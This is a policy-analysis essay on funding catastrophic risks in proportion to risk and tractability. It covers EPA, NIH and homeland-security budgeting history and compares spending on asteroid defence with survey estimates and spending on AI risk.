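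- **Production costs.** Each doubling in the output of a product tends to cut its unit cost by a fixed percentage, a pattern known as an experience curve. Logarithmic returns predict this if producers learn in proportion to their output and if separate improvements multiply each other's effect.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) adds mathematics to the list. Mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year, although the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially.

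The evidence is only suggestive. When output stays steady while budgets grow, each dollar achieves less than it used to, but the cause may have nothing to do with how much people have already spent. Cotton-Barratt concedes that it is unclear whether the trend in drug approvals arises only because the easy discoveries have been made. He calls the law a good first approximation, like Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially. None of his examples concerns reducing the probability of a catastrophe.

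Cotton-Barratt also reports a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors. It found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in new ones. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well a count of contributors measures progress.

If the finding is right, risk per dollar exaggerates the case for funding a new field. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar achieves 100 times as much in a field with a hundredth of the money, other things being equal. Under square-root returns, it achieves only ten times as much. In a young field, each doubling of spending also achieves more than the last, so the field's tractability, measured as progress per doubling, rises as it grows.

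### The hundredfold range

Kwa uses logarithmic returns to put limits on tractability. In his example, Amy believes cause A is 300 times larger than cause B. Bernard agrees, but says A might be 100 times less tractable, so B should get a third as much money as A. Kwa thinks Bernard's claim is much stronger than it sounds.

His baseline is a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10 percent chance of solving. If another problem were ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve an expected one percent, so reaching 10 percent would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. He thinks most problems that are solvable at all are easier than that. With 1,000 times the resources, he would expect humanity to have much better than a 10 percent chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. One doubling would solve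 a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and important problems that easy to solve are rare. Most problems should therefore lie within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction, a hundredfold range.

The arithmetic becomes extreme quickly, as the spending needed to solve a tenth of a problem shows.

| Share of the problem solved by each doubling | Spending needed to solve a tenth of it |
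|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1.07 times the current level |
| 10 percent | 2 times |
| 1 percent | about 1,000 times |
| 0.1 percent | about 10³⁰ times |

80,000 Hours' scores for tractability go down to 0.01 percent of a problem solved per doubling of resources. Under logarithmic returns, no real budget could solve much of such a problem, so the score makes sense only if returns are not logarithmic or the problem may be impossible to solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a post announcing the scoring system, used a narrower range. It suggested that a doubling might cut the damage from an easy problem by 10 to 100 percent and solve one percent of a slow one, which is the same hundredfold range as Kwa's.

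The upper end of the range follows from the definition, because doubling the resources cannot solve more than the whole problem. But the lower end rests on intuitions about what 1,000 times the resources could do. For the Mars example, Kwa's evidence is Elon Musk's opinion that three launches a day of his Starship rocket would be enough.

In the comments on Kwa's post, two people disagreed about the chance that a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without success will solve it in the next 100. One thought the chance was probably above one percent, since she might find some trick. The other thought less than one percent was reasonable if she had tried every tool she knew and could not learn new ones. They did not settle whether a real field is more like a student who can learn new tools or one who cannot. Researchers can usually borrow methods from elsewhere,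 which favours the higher figure.

If the hundredfold range holds and one risk has more than 100 times as much risk per dollar as another, the next dollar should go to the first. If it has 10,000 times as much, the next dollar does at least 100 times as much good there. Typical problems should differ by less than the full hundredfold, so smaller gaps in risk per dollar are also evidence of underfunding, though weaker.

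### Exceptions to the range

Kwa lists three kinds of problem that may fall outside it. One kind has constant returns, like clearing a backyard full of trash. For these problems, only the share of the problem that a dollar removes matters, not how little people have already spent. One commenter pointed out that returns would eventually diminish even here, because only so many trucks fit in a backyard.

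Other problems may be impossible. People do not fund research into teleportation, because the laws of physics may forbid it. The rest may be solvable, but researchers have no idea how to attack them. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity for this reason, although success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize.

A risk's expected tractability can fall below the range if there is only a small chance that work on it can help. Suppose a risk would be as tractable as Kwa's baseline if anything could reduce it, but there is a 99 percent chance that nothing can. Doubling the resources spent on it then solves an expected 0.1 percent of the problem, which is 100 times less than the baseline and ten times below the bottom of the range. Bernard can defend his claim by arguing that progress on cause A may be impossible,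 but not just by arguing that it is very hard.

Spending can also do harm. One commenter gave the example of wild animals, whose welfare is so poorly understood that it is hard to tell whether a measure helps or hurts them on balance. The expected effect of doubling spending could then be close to zero or negative, however large the problem.

### What the assumption leaves out

One commenter on Kwa's post called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting assumption for people who know nothing about a problem's structure. When Covid-19 appeared, nothing had been spent on a vaccine for it. The commenter argued that increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not have given an appreciable chance of solving the problem, because neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people, but that increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion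 would have. Early money can be valuable if it attracts later money, which might restore something like logarithmic returns, but far more than $2 million was clearly coming for Covid anyway.

This objection weakens the hundredfold range most for the best-understood risks. If engineers can price a telescope or a vaccine factory, planners should use those costs, and the tractability of the next doubling can be anything from zero to 100 percent. If no one knows the costs, the range is a reasonable default, but it applies to the average over many possible worlds, and in any one of them the next doubling may achieve nothing.

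Lizka (2025), in *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, is sympathetic to the hundredfold argument but thinks people apply it too widely. Back-of-the-envelope calculations (BOTECs) of importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) work best for narrow, similar problems that people can imagine solving, such as malaria and diabetes. They are much less reliable for broad or speculative ones, where today's solutions may address only a small part of the problem. Lizka thinks no amount of technical research on AI alignment could bring the risk from rogue AI agents close to zero. If an approach can address only a thousandth of a problem, even unlimited spending on that approach will not solve one percent of the problem.

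Lizka shows how assuming a limited range for tractability can make a cause look better even though the work hasn't changed. Suppose a programme to vaccinate 100 people is redefined to include another 100,000 in a war zone, whom health workers can hardly reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold. Neglectedness barely changes, because hardly any money goes to the extra people. Tractability falls about a thousandfold, because the next dollar still vaccinates the same people as before. If the analyst assumes that tractability can fall by a factor of 100 at most, the programme looks at least ten times better than it did. Analysts can easily overrate broad causes in this way by accident.

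The opposite mistake is to define the problem broadly and the spending narrowly. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people consciously trying to solve the problem, and accounts for other helpful work by lowering its estimate of tractability. The adjustment can be large. Suppose a risk receives $10 million of direct spending and $990 million of other spending that helps just as much, and doubling the whole $1 billion would solve 10 percent of the problem. Doubling only the direct spending would raise the total by 1 percent and solve about 0.14 percent of the problem. An analyst who counts only the $10 million gets a risk per dollar 100 times too high, and will be badly wrong unless she also lowers her estimate of tractability about 70-fold. Reason made this kind of objection to Posner's bioterrorism figure.

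Even with consistent definitions, multiplying average values of the three factors can give a badly wrong answer if the factors are related. In Moorhouse's example, a coin toss decides which of two puzzles is in a box. One pays $1,000 but has less than a 0.1 percent chance of being solved in an hour. The other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about one half, which suggests that an hour's work is worth about $250. It is actually worth less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the nearly impossible puzzle.

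Catastrophic risks may have the same structure. If a danger is large mainly in the possible worlds where it is hard to prevent, a planner who multiplies its average size by its average tractability will overestimate the return on spending. She can avoid the error by estimating the return in each world and then averaging.

### Neglect and the capacity to absorb money

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on 80,000 Hours' framework, argues that the effective-altruism movement prizes neglectedness with very little justification. One reason for doubt is that extreme neglect may be a sign that a problem is intractable. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of ill health worldwide. Very few institutes try to prevent its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think this is very hard.

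There are also practical barriers unrelated to science. A commenter on Kwa's post imagined a brilliant plan to reduce air pollution in China that donors could not fund because of rules on foreign funding. The same person had once assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for philanthropy and rejected it because no organisations seemed to be working on it.

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can turn into useful work over a given period. It depends on how many organisations and trained people the field has, and on how quickly it can add more. Beyond that capacity, extra money achieves little in the short run, even if the risk is enormous and the budget tiny. For example, a field with no organisations has a very high risk per dollar spent but almost no capacity, so the next dollar may achieve nothing.

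Donors can increase a field's capacity by paying to found organisations and train researchers, though the commenter who looked at extreme heat doubted that this would produce logarithmic returns. If it works, a sensible budget for a neglected risk starts small, with most of the money going to people and institutions, and grows as they can use more. Comparing this year's budget with this year's risk would then show a large gap even if the plan were good.

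Judgements of tractability can also be wrong. Many people once argued that treating HIV in sub-Saharan Africa was infeasible and too expensive, but treatment later reached millions of people there. 80,000 Hours sees a benefit in trying neglected problems because a problem that has had no attention could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think.

Lizka suggests that, for a particular decision, it is sometimes better to skip the three factors and ask what extra money would buy, such as new researchers, and what they would probably achieve. *I and T N are fundamentally different*, a short forum post, gives one reason why this helps. A cause's importance tends to carry over to every project within it, but its tractability and neglectedness do not. A single tractability figure for a risk is therefore an average over projects that may differ greatly, and a planner who knows which project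 the next dollar would fund does not need the average.

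## What happened when governments tried to match budgets to risk?

American officials have argued over how budgets should reflect risk in at least three fields: pollution control, medical research and protection against terrorism. In each, critics found that spending on each danger did not match the harm it did, and they wanted the money moved. Most of these dangers were familiar, such as cancer and polluted water, and analysts knew far more about them than anyone knows about global catastrophes. Even so, officials rarely knew what additional spending would achieve.

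### Ranking problems at the EPA

In 1986 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked roughly 75 of its senior managers and experts to compare the risks from 31 environmental problems, from pesticide residues to global warming. Their report, *Unfinished Business*, came out in 1987. Richard Morgenstern, who directed the study, explained its method in a conference paper, *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987).

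Four groups worked for about nine months. One ranked the problems by cancer risk, one by other harm to health, one by damage to ecosystems, and one by "welfare" effects such as lost visibility and damage to materials. They did not try to add the four kinds of harm together. Each group considered the risk that remained with existing controls in place, but not what it would cost to reduce that risk or whether anyone knew how. Morgenstern wrote that leaving out these questions made the project more manageable and less threatening to the participants, since the results would not translate directly into priorities.

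The data were worse than the staff had hoped. For example, they had reasonably good information on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, which together posed a moderately high risk, but hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might belong in the same category. The groups had to guess whether the 30 were a small part of the problem or the worst of it. They ended up with a ranking of the problems, without quantities. Leslie Roberts reported in Science in 1990 that the staff claimed problem 2 was worse than problem 13, but never that it was definitely worse than problem 3. A ranking is not enough to set a proportional budget, which requires knowing how many times larger one risk is than another.

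The ranking did show a mismatch with the agency's work, which followed public opinion more closely than it followed the experts' judgement.

| Problem | Experts' ranking of the risk | EPA effort | Public concern in polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
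| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Pesticides | High or medium on all four lists | Low | Medium |

According to Roberts, the EPA in 1987 was spending several billion dollars on cleaning up waste and several million, about a thousandth as much, on the larger risks of indoor air pollution and climate change. If tractability varies by no more than the hundredfold range that Kwa proposed, the next dollar would have done at least ten times as much good on those risks as on waste.

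That calculation counts only the EPA's own money. In 1987 the agency paid about 8 percent of the national cost of pollution control, while private firms and households paid 63 percent, according to *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. The gap in total spending may have been much smaller than a thousandfold, or larger.

Morgenstern did not think the mismatch proved that the budget was wrong. Some risks looked small because the EPA had spent heavily on them, as with water pollution from factories and cities, and they might grow again if the spending stopped. Because the staff ranked remaining risks, their results could suggest where to add money but not where to cut it. Hazardous waste was different because its risks appeared low even though nobody had spent large amounts on controlling them.

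He still suspected that money should move towards high-risk problems that were receiving little effort. The first actions in any programme tend to be the most cost-effective, he argued, and the first actions against a large risk, such as research and public education, are probably very good value in absolute terms. He acknowledged that the EPA had not done the analysis to support either claim. His argument resembles the risk-per-dollar test, but it relies on diminishing returns instead of measuring tractability.

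### The Science Advisory Board's second look

William Reilly, who took over the EPA in 1989, asked its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, to check the rankings. The board's ecologists ranked the problems again, but its health experts refused to, and the members eventually settled on an unranked list of 11 problems they all considered serious. They thought the EPA staff had been broadly right but had overlooked habitat destruction and the extinction of species. William Cooper, who led the ecologists, complained that it made "no damn scientific sense" for the 31 categories to mirror the agency's existing programmes.

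The EPA board's report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), makes ten recommendations, two of which imply different rules. The first is to target "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", which is close to the equal-marginal rule. The fifth is to focus whatever budget the agency controls on the problems that "pose the most serious risks", which is closer to the proportional rule. An official can follow both only if the largest risks are also the cheapest to reduce. The subcommittee on strategy preferred the first. According to *Challenges to environmental engineers*, it concluded that the EPA should set priorities by the potential for reducing risk.

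Reilly could do little with either rule. One of his policy officials told Roberts that about 80 percent of the budget was "cast in stone" by existing laws, salaries and rent. The administrator had formal discretion over another 15 percent, but Congress had made its wishes so clear that he would have been foolish to use it. That left 5 percent, or about $85 million of the EPA's 1991 operating budget of $1.7 billion (both in 1982 dollars). Without formal approval from Congress, the agency could move no more than $1 million at a time between programmes within the same appropriation.

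Within these limits, Reilly's staff asked programme heads for four-year plans built around reducing risk, and analysed how much risk reduction each proposed change in the 1991 budget would gain or lose. Roberts noted that budgets for climate change and radon were rising while funding for hazardous waste stayed fairly steady.

National spending was moving in a different direction. GAO cited an EPA projection that the annual cost of controlling land pollution, which includes waste disposal and the cleanup of old sites, would grow nearly two and a half times between 1987 and 2000, to $46 billion. The cost of air and water programmes would grow by about 70 percent. These increases came from existing laws, so a new ranking of risks could not affect them unless Congress changed those laws. GAO wanted Congress to weigh relative risk along with the cost and feasibility of reducing it.

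### Worst things first or best buys first

"Worst first" became a slogan in Congress in the early 1990s. President George H. W. Bush promised in 1991 to use risk in budgeting for health and safety, and Representative Don Ritter wanted the EPA to allocate research money to the worst environmental risks first. In *Not by Risk Alone* (Yale Law Journal, 1992), Shifrin agreed that the existing system was haphazard, since Congress funded research through separate sections of many different laws and nobody ever compared all the programmes at once. But she thought ranking risks by size would push aside other legitimate considerations, including scientific uncertainty, the fair distribution of risk, comparisons of ways to reduce it, and the cost of changing course.

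She also described how budget-cutters could ruin small programmes. The EPA requested $11.3 million in 1991 for research on preventing pollution, less than the cost of cleaning up a single failed recycling plant. Officials called the subject a top priority, but one science administrator doubted that so little money would buy much research. When Congress cuts every programme by the same percentage at the end of a budget round, some become too small to produce anything useful. Spending in proportion to risk can likewise leave projects that need a lump sum with too little money to work.

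In November 1992 Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, held a conference on the EPA's approach. Finkel and Golding published the papers in *Worst Things First*. Defenders of ranking by risk could argue that the EPA had at least rough estimates of risk, whereas nobody had comparable estimates of what money could achieve across 31 problems. Those who preferred to fund whatever reduced risk most per dollar answered that this ignorance was a reason to study solutions, because officials can't decide what to do from a list of dangers alone.

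Ranking problems by size also gives officials no rule for when to stop spending on one and move to the next. If they take the worst problem first and keep spending until they have solved it, a problem as large as global warming could absorb the whole budget. Under the equal-marginal rule, they should move on when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

Some speakers rejected both approaches. The biologist Barry Commoner wanted industry to stop producing pollutants, and thought comparisons of risk distracted from this. The sociologist Robert Bullard argued that the EPA should protect the poor and minority communities that bore the most pollution, an unequal burden that a national total of expected harm does not show. According to the publisher's account of *Worst Things First?*, participants generally accepted that there were several legitimate ways to target resources but clashed over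 whether they were compatible, and broadly acknowledged that the country was not ready to agree on a method.

The EPA's advisers later moved closer to favoring the options that reduce the most risk per dollar. *The role of risk in environmental decision making*, a conference paper on the advisers' update of their 1990 report, describes a plan to list the risks together with cost-effective ways to reduce them.

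### Medical research and the burden of disease

The same argument arose over the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, with a budget of $11.9 billion in 1996. Some members of Congress thought that AIDS and breast cancer received more than their share. Agnew's *Decisions, Decisions* reported that Representative Ernest Istook was concerned that the diseases costing taxpayers the most might not be getting a proportionate amount of research money, and it described the idea of proportionate funding as "body-count budgeting". Johnson's *Disease Funding and NIH Priority Setting* (1998) reported that the NIH said it followed scientific opportunity, while its critics thought it followed politics.

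In the New England Journal of Medicine in 1999, Gross, Anderson and Powe compared the 1996 funding for 29 conditions with six measures of the harm each one caused. The broadest measure was the disability-adjusted life-year, which adds years of life lost to early death to years lived with an illness, weighted by the illness's severity. A correlation of 1 would mean that funding and harm rose together in an exact straight line, and a correlation of 0 would mean they had no linear relationship.

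| Measure of burden | Correlation with NIH funding |
|---|---|
| New cases | No significant relationship |
| Existing cases | No significant relationship |
| Days in hospital | No significant relationship |
| Deaths | 0.40 |
| Years of life lost | 0.42 |
| Disability-adjusted life-years | 0.62 |

Differences in disability-adjusted life-years accounted for about 38 percent of the variation in funding (the square of the last figure). AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received more funding than Gross and colleagues predicted, whether they based the prediction on deaths, years of life lost or disability-adjusted life-years. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, conditions around birth, and peptic ulcers received less than predicted on all three measures. Some other diseases were above the prediction on one measure and below it on another.

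The link later weakened. In more recent figures for 27 diseases, measures of burden explain at most about 3 percent of the variation in NIH funding, and less than 10 percent when HIV/AIDS is excluded. A surge in Alzheimer's funding explains much of the recent decline. These figures cover a different set of diseases from the 1999 study, so the results are not strictly comparable.

Correlation is also a weak test of the proportional rule, because funding can rise steadily with burden and still be far from proportional to it. If three diseases had burdens of 1, 2 and 3 and received $100 million, $110 million and $120 million, the correlation would be perfect, but the disease with the largest burden would get only 1.2 times as much money as the one with the smallest, despite having three times the burden.

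The health economists Alan Williams, Gavin Mooney and Virginia Wiseman raised a more basic objection around 2000. They argued that the total burden of a disease is the wrong quantity for setting priorities, because a health service can only choose between changes in what it does. Under the equal-marginal rule, it needs to know what each change would cost and how much health it would add.

Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez, who led the international effort to measure the burden of disease, replied to Williams that their estimates had other uses. The estimates allow governments to track changes in health over time, and they draw attention to conditions such as depression that disable many people but kill few. Murray and Lopez saw burden and cost-effectiveness as complementary.

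The economists' argument is strongest for treatment, where doctors can measure results. The results of research are unknown in advance, which is the situation Cotton-Barratt's case for logarithmic returns covers. If funders cannot tell which disease is easier to make progress on, the size of the burden is one of the few guides they have. But sometimes they can tell. Peptic ulcers looked underfunded in the 1999 comparison, although doctors already knew that a bacterium caused most of them and that a short course of antibiotics could cure them, so existing drugs could remove much of the remaining burden.

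The NIH's appeal to scientific opportunity was therefore the right kind of answer, since it was a claim about what the next dollar would achieve. But the agency offered no measure of opportunity that outsiders could check, so it could have defended almost any budget in the same way, including one shaped by politics.

### Security grants after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government sent billions of dollars to states and cities to prepare for terrorism. Congress guaranteed every state at least 0.75 percent of the main state grant programme. Together with smaller guarantees for some territories, these minimums took up about 40 percent of the money. Wyoming had less than 0.2 percent of the country's population, so its guaranteed share was more than four times what it would have received if the money had been divided by population, and few people would have considered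 it a likely target. In 2004 the commission investigating the attacks urged Congress to allocate the money strictly by risk and vulnerability.

The usual formula for terrorism risk estimates the expected loss by multiplying the chance that someone attempts an attack (threat), the chance that the attack succeeds (vulnerability), and the harm it would do (consequence). This was hard to estimate because there had been few attacks to learn from. In 2005 researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, compared simple substitutes for the estimate with a commercial model that simulated attacks. They found that population weighted by density was a better guide to a city's risk than population alone. Allocating money by density-weighted population concentrates it on places like New York.

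The Department of Homeland Security used a more elaborate score, and in 2006 it added a measure of effectiveness. A city's risk score counted for two-thirds of the result, and a review of its proposed projects counted for one-third. New York's grant for high-risk cities fell by about 40 percent, from $207 million to $124 million. Officials attributed the cut partly to the quality of the city's proposals, and New York's politicians were furious. The department was trying to consider what the money would buy, but reviewers were grading applications, and a badly written application is weak evidence that a city cannot use money well.

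By 2008 the formula gave 20 percent of the weight to threat and 80 percent to vulnerability and consequence together, with half of the 80 percent coming from population. Congress's auditors called the general approach reasonable but found that the department had given every state and city a vulnerability score of 1.0. Since multiplying by 1.0 changes nothing, vulnerability had no effect on the results. The grants were largely supposed to reduce vulnerability, but a city's score the next year would not reflect how well it had used its money.

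In 2007 Congress roughly halved the share of grant money guaranteed to each state but did not abolish it. The grants then matched estimated risk more closely, but nobody established how much risk the money removed, which is a quantity Brunet's model of such grants depends on.

### How a ranking can misdirect a budget

Many agencies assess catastrophic risks with labels instead of numbers. In *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, Rozell (2015) argued that these systems are simple and intuitive but often inconsistent with quantitative estimates. He recommended using simple numerical models and having managers review the results.

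Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the most common version, a table that combines a rating for frequency with a rating for severity. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as "high". A danger with a frequency of 0.55 and a severity of 0.55 is high on both scales, so it gets top priority. A danger with a frequency of 0.45 and a severity of 1 is high on only one, so it gets medium priority. But the expected loss (frequency times severity) is 0.30 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so the table ranks them in the wrong order.

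Cox showed that such errors are worst when severe events are also the rarest. In that case, which includes catastrophic risks, the table can do worse than choosing at random. A table whose lowest frequency class is "less than once in a thousand years" also gives equally severe events the same rating whether they are expected every 2,000 years or every 2 million years.

Better numbers would solve only part of the problem. Hammitt objected that ranking dangers by size ignores the cost of reducing them. Cox (2009) argued in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that even a ranking of risk-reducing measures can fail if their results are uncertain and correlated, because the best set of measures may not consist of the best individual ones.

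For example, suppose a government can afford to clean up two of three sites, at equal cost. Sites A and B contain the same chemical, which has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is, each cleanup saves 100 lives, and if not, neither saves anyone. Site C contains a different chemical with an independent 50 percent chance of being dangerous, and cleaning it up saves 90 lives if it is. The expected number of lives saved is 50 each for A and B and 45 for C, so a government that ranks sites by expected lives saved would choose A and B.

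| Choice | Expected lives saved | Chance of saving nobody |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 50 percent |
| A and C | 95 | 25 percent |

A government that wants to avoid the worst outcome might sensibly give up five expected lives to halve the chance of saving nobody. Scoring sites individually can't produce this choice, because the value of cleaning up B depends on whether the government has already chosen A. If the government cares only about the expected number of lives saved, the ranking gives the right answer here.

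Such a government can still choose badly when measures overlap. Suppose a port scanner would prevent 10 expected deaths from smuggled weapons, an intelligence unit 9, and a flood barrier 6, all at the same cost. If the scanner and the intelligence unit would mostly stop the same plots, a government that funds them because they rank highest might prevent only 11 deaths, while the scanner and the flood barrier would prevent 16.

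### The cost of uneven spending

While the EPA was ranking dangers, a team at Harvard was comparing the cost of 587 life-saving measures in the United States. Tengs, Adams and colleagues (1995), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, collected published estimates and adjusted them to make them comparable. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

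Under the equal-marginal rule, the last dollar spent on each programme would save the same amount of life. A summary by a member of the team, published by the think tank NCPA, shows how widely real programmes could differ. Heart transplants added about 1,600 years of life annually for $253 million, or $158,000 per year of life. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $2.8 million annually and saved at most one life per decade, or $5.4 million per year of life. Spending that $2.8 million on transplants at their average cost would have added about 18 years of life instead of about half a year.

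In a 1996 chapter, Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated the total loss from such differences. They took 185 of the measures, which together cost the country about $21 billion a year and prevented about 57,000 early deaths. They calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures on the list would have prevented about 60,000 more, a difference Graham called "statistical murder".

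In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, a critique of how people used the research, Heinzerling objected that Graham had encouraged readers to blame federal regulations for 60,000 deaths a year, which the data did not show. Many of the costly rules against toxic substances in the data had never taken effect, so abandoning them would have freed no money. She also argued that the results depended on controversial moral judgements about whose lives are worth saving. For example, counting years of life gives more weight to saving a child than an elderly person.

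The total is therefore much less certain than the differences between individual measures, some of which are too large to result from changes in method. The calculation also assumes that someone can move the money, but hospitals, factories, drivers and government agencies pay for safety out of separate budgets. If a regulator drops an expensive rule for phosphorus plants, the owners keep the $2.8 million a year, and it pays for heart transplants only if the government taxes it and spends it on them.

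## How large is the gap between AI and asteroid spending?

Tengs and Graham could compare heart transplants with radiation controls because they had estimates of what each measure saved. Nobody has such estimates for AI and asteroid spending, so a comparison has to start with risk per dollar.

### How likely is a deadly impact?

In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) uses two impact frequencies from a 2023 American planetary defence plan. An impact that causes mass casualties in one area has a chance of about 1 in 20,000 in any year, or about 1 in 2,000 over ten years. One that might cause civilisation to collapse has a chance of about 1 in 700,000 in any year, or about 1 in 70,000 over ten years.

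Converting these into expected deaths requires a guess about the death toll. Suppose the larger impact killed a quarter of the world's 8.2 billion people, Boslough's threshold for a global catastrophe. That is about 2 billion deaths, or 2,900 a year on average. If every local impact killed a million people, local impacts would add 50 deaths a year. A million is a high estimate because most objects would land in the ocean or on thinly populated land. The total is about 3,000 a year, the same as the 1994 estimate that Boslough cites. Large impacts account for nearly all of the expected deaths, even though they are 35 times rarer than local ones.

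Chevalier treats these frequencies as the risk before anyone did anything about it. The remaining risk is lower, but estimates of how much lower differ widely. She roughly guesses that NASA's work since 2015 has permanently halved the danger, as long as someone keeps watching the sky. That work includes DART, a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid big enough to destroy a city. Boslough's figure of about 100 deaths a year implies a thirtyfold reduction. None of the large asteroids found so far is due to hit Earth for at least a century.

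In *The Worst Case*, the philosopher Joel Marks (2022) worries about objects like the one that struck Chicxulub in Mexico 66 million years ago, which was about 10 kilometres wide. Astronomers could not detect such an object until it was about as close to the Sun as Jupiter is, and it might then reach Earth in less than a year. Building and launching an interceptor from scratch would take far longer. He also cites an estimate that comets hit Earth about 100 times less often than asteroids but can carry more than 100 times the energy, so the two may be about equally destructive over time. Cataloguing near-Earth asteroids does little to protect against comets arriving from the outer solar system.

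If an impact on the scale of Chicxulub happened every 66 million years and killed everyone, it would average about 120 deaths a year. Adding these deaths would roughly double Boslough's estimate, if it excludes such impacts, but barely change the older figure of 3,000. One impact is a poor basis for a rate, so this is only a rough indication of the scale of the danger Marks has in mind.

By contrast, Marks reported that astronomers were tracking about 25,000 of the more than one million smaller objects that could destroy a city and have orbits that come near Earth's. Most of the risk of a local disaster therefore remains, though it contributes little to the expected deaths. The estimated chance that any one object will hit Earth can also change quickly. Chevalier notes that the estimate for 2024 YR4, an asteroid big enough to destroy a city, peaked at 3 percent in February 2025, before astronomers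 concluded that it was no longer a threat.

### What governments spend on asteroids

NASA requested $304.2 million for planetary defence in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. It had spent $296.7 million in 2024, according to its *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). Most of the request, $266.3 million, was for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will look for asteroids. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports that Congress gave the telescope $300 million.

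The final total for 2026 is less certain because NASA had not released its 2026 spending plan by 20 April, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). If the rest of planetary defence received the $38 million that NASA requested, the total is about $338 million.

Congress had not passed a 2027 budget by mid-November 2026. The White House had asked for a 26 percent cut to NASA's planetary science division, which funds planetary defence. House appropriators rejected the cuts and set aside at least $283.7 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The American Geophysical Union's summary of the bill says the money is meant to keep its launch on schedule (AGU, 2026). With the $41 million NASA had projected for its other planetary defence work, the total is about $325 million.

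The Senate's version would give NASA's science programmes $7.43 billion, slightly more than in 2026 (Smith, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, 12 November 2026). Casey Dreier wrote in The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* that a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, and that the next Congress would very likely have to settle the final figures.

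US spending on planetary defence is at a peak. NASA projected that the total would fall from $346 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028 and stay near that level, because most of the work on the telescope would be finished. A comparison made in 2026 therefore uses a US figure that is temporarily raised by a single large item.

Europe's main contribution is Hera, a spacecraft launched in 2024 to inspect the asteroid that DART hit. Chevalier puts its cost at $398 million over several years, and extrapolates that Europe spends $193 million a year, an estimate she calls generous. That is about half of US spending per person. She says other countries are not spending meaningfully.

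The world total for 2026 is therefore about $530 million. This excludes spending on general astronomy that also helps, such as the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which Marks expects to find many of the missing objects.

### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Lee collects estimates for AI from opinion surveys. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The institute also surveyed the public.

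| Group | Median estimate by 2100 |
|---|---|
| AI specialists | 12 percent |
| Experts in other fields | 6.16 percent |
| General public | 5 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.13 percent |

The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers a different question in the same year. It covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which need not involve mass death, and set no deadline. The median answer was 5 percent. When the question specified that the cause would be a human inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10 percent. The second event is narrower than the first, so it cannot be more likely, which suggests that wording alone can double a median.

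Medians also hide wide disagreement. Chevalier observes that some experts put the chance of extinction from AI as low as the chance of a devastating asteroid impact. Both surveys took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the answers don't reflect the rapid advances since then. Lee suggests that the same forecasters might now expect the danger sooner. The estimates are useful as a range, but they don't measure expert opinion in 2026.

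Comparing these estimates with the asteroid figures requires converting them from probabilities by 2100 to probabilities per decade. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, the superforecasters' estimate becomes 0.27 percent per decade, the public's 0.64 percent and the AI specialists' 1.5 percent. An even spread is the simplest assumption, but the danger depends on when very capable AI arrives. If all the risk fell within one decade, the chance for that decade would be about eight times higher.

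The smallest toll that counts as a catastrophe in the tournament's question is a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people. Using this figure understates the harm if some forecasters had extinction in mind.

The AI figures are estimates of the risk that remains after the precautions forecasters expected people to take, because the forecasters were predicting what would actually happen. The asteroid frequencies of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 700,000 don't account for precautions, so the comparison below also uses Boslough's lower figure.

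### What the world spends on AI risk

AI safety has no single budget line like NASA's for planetary defence. Lee uses a worldwide figure of $100 million to $200 million a year, from a 2023 overview of the field's funding. The total has probably grown since then.

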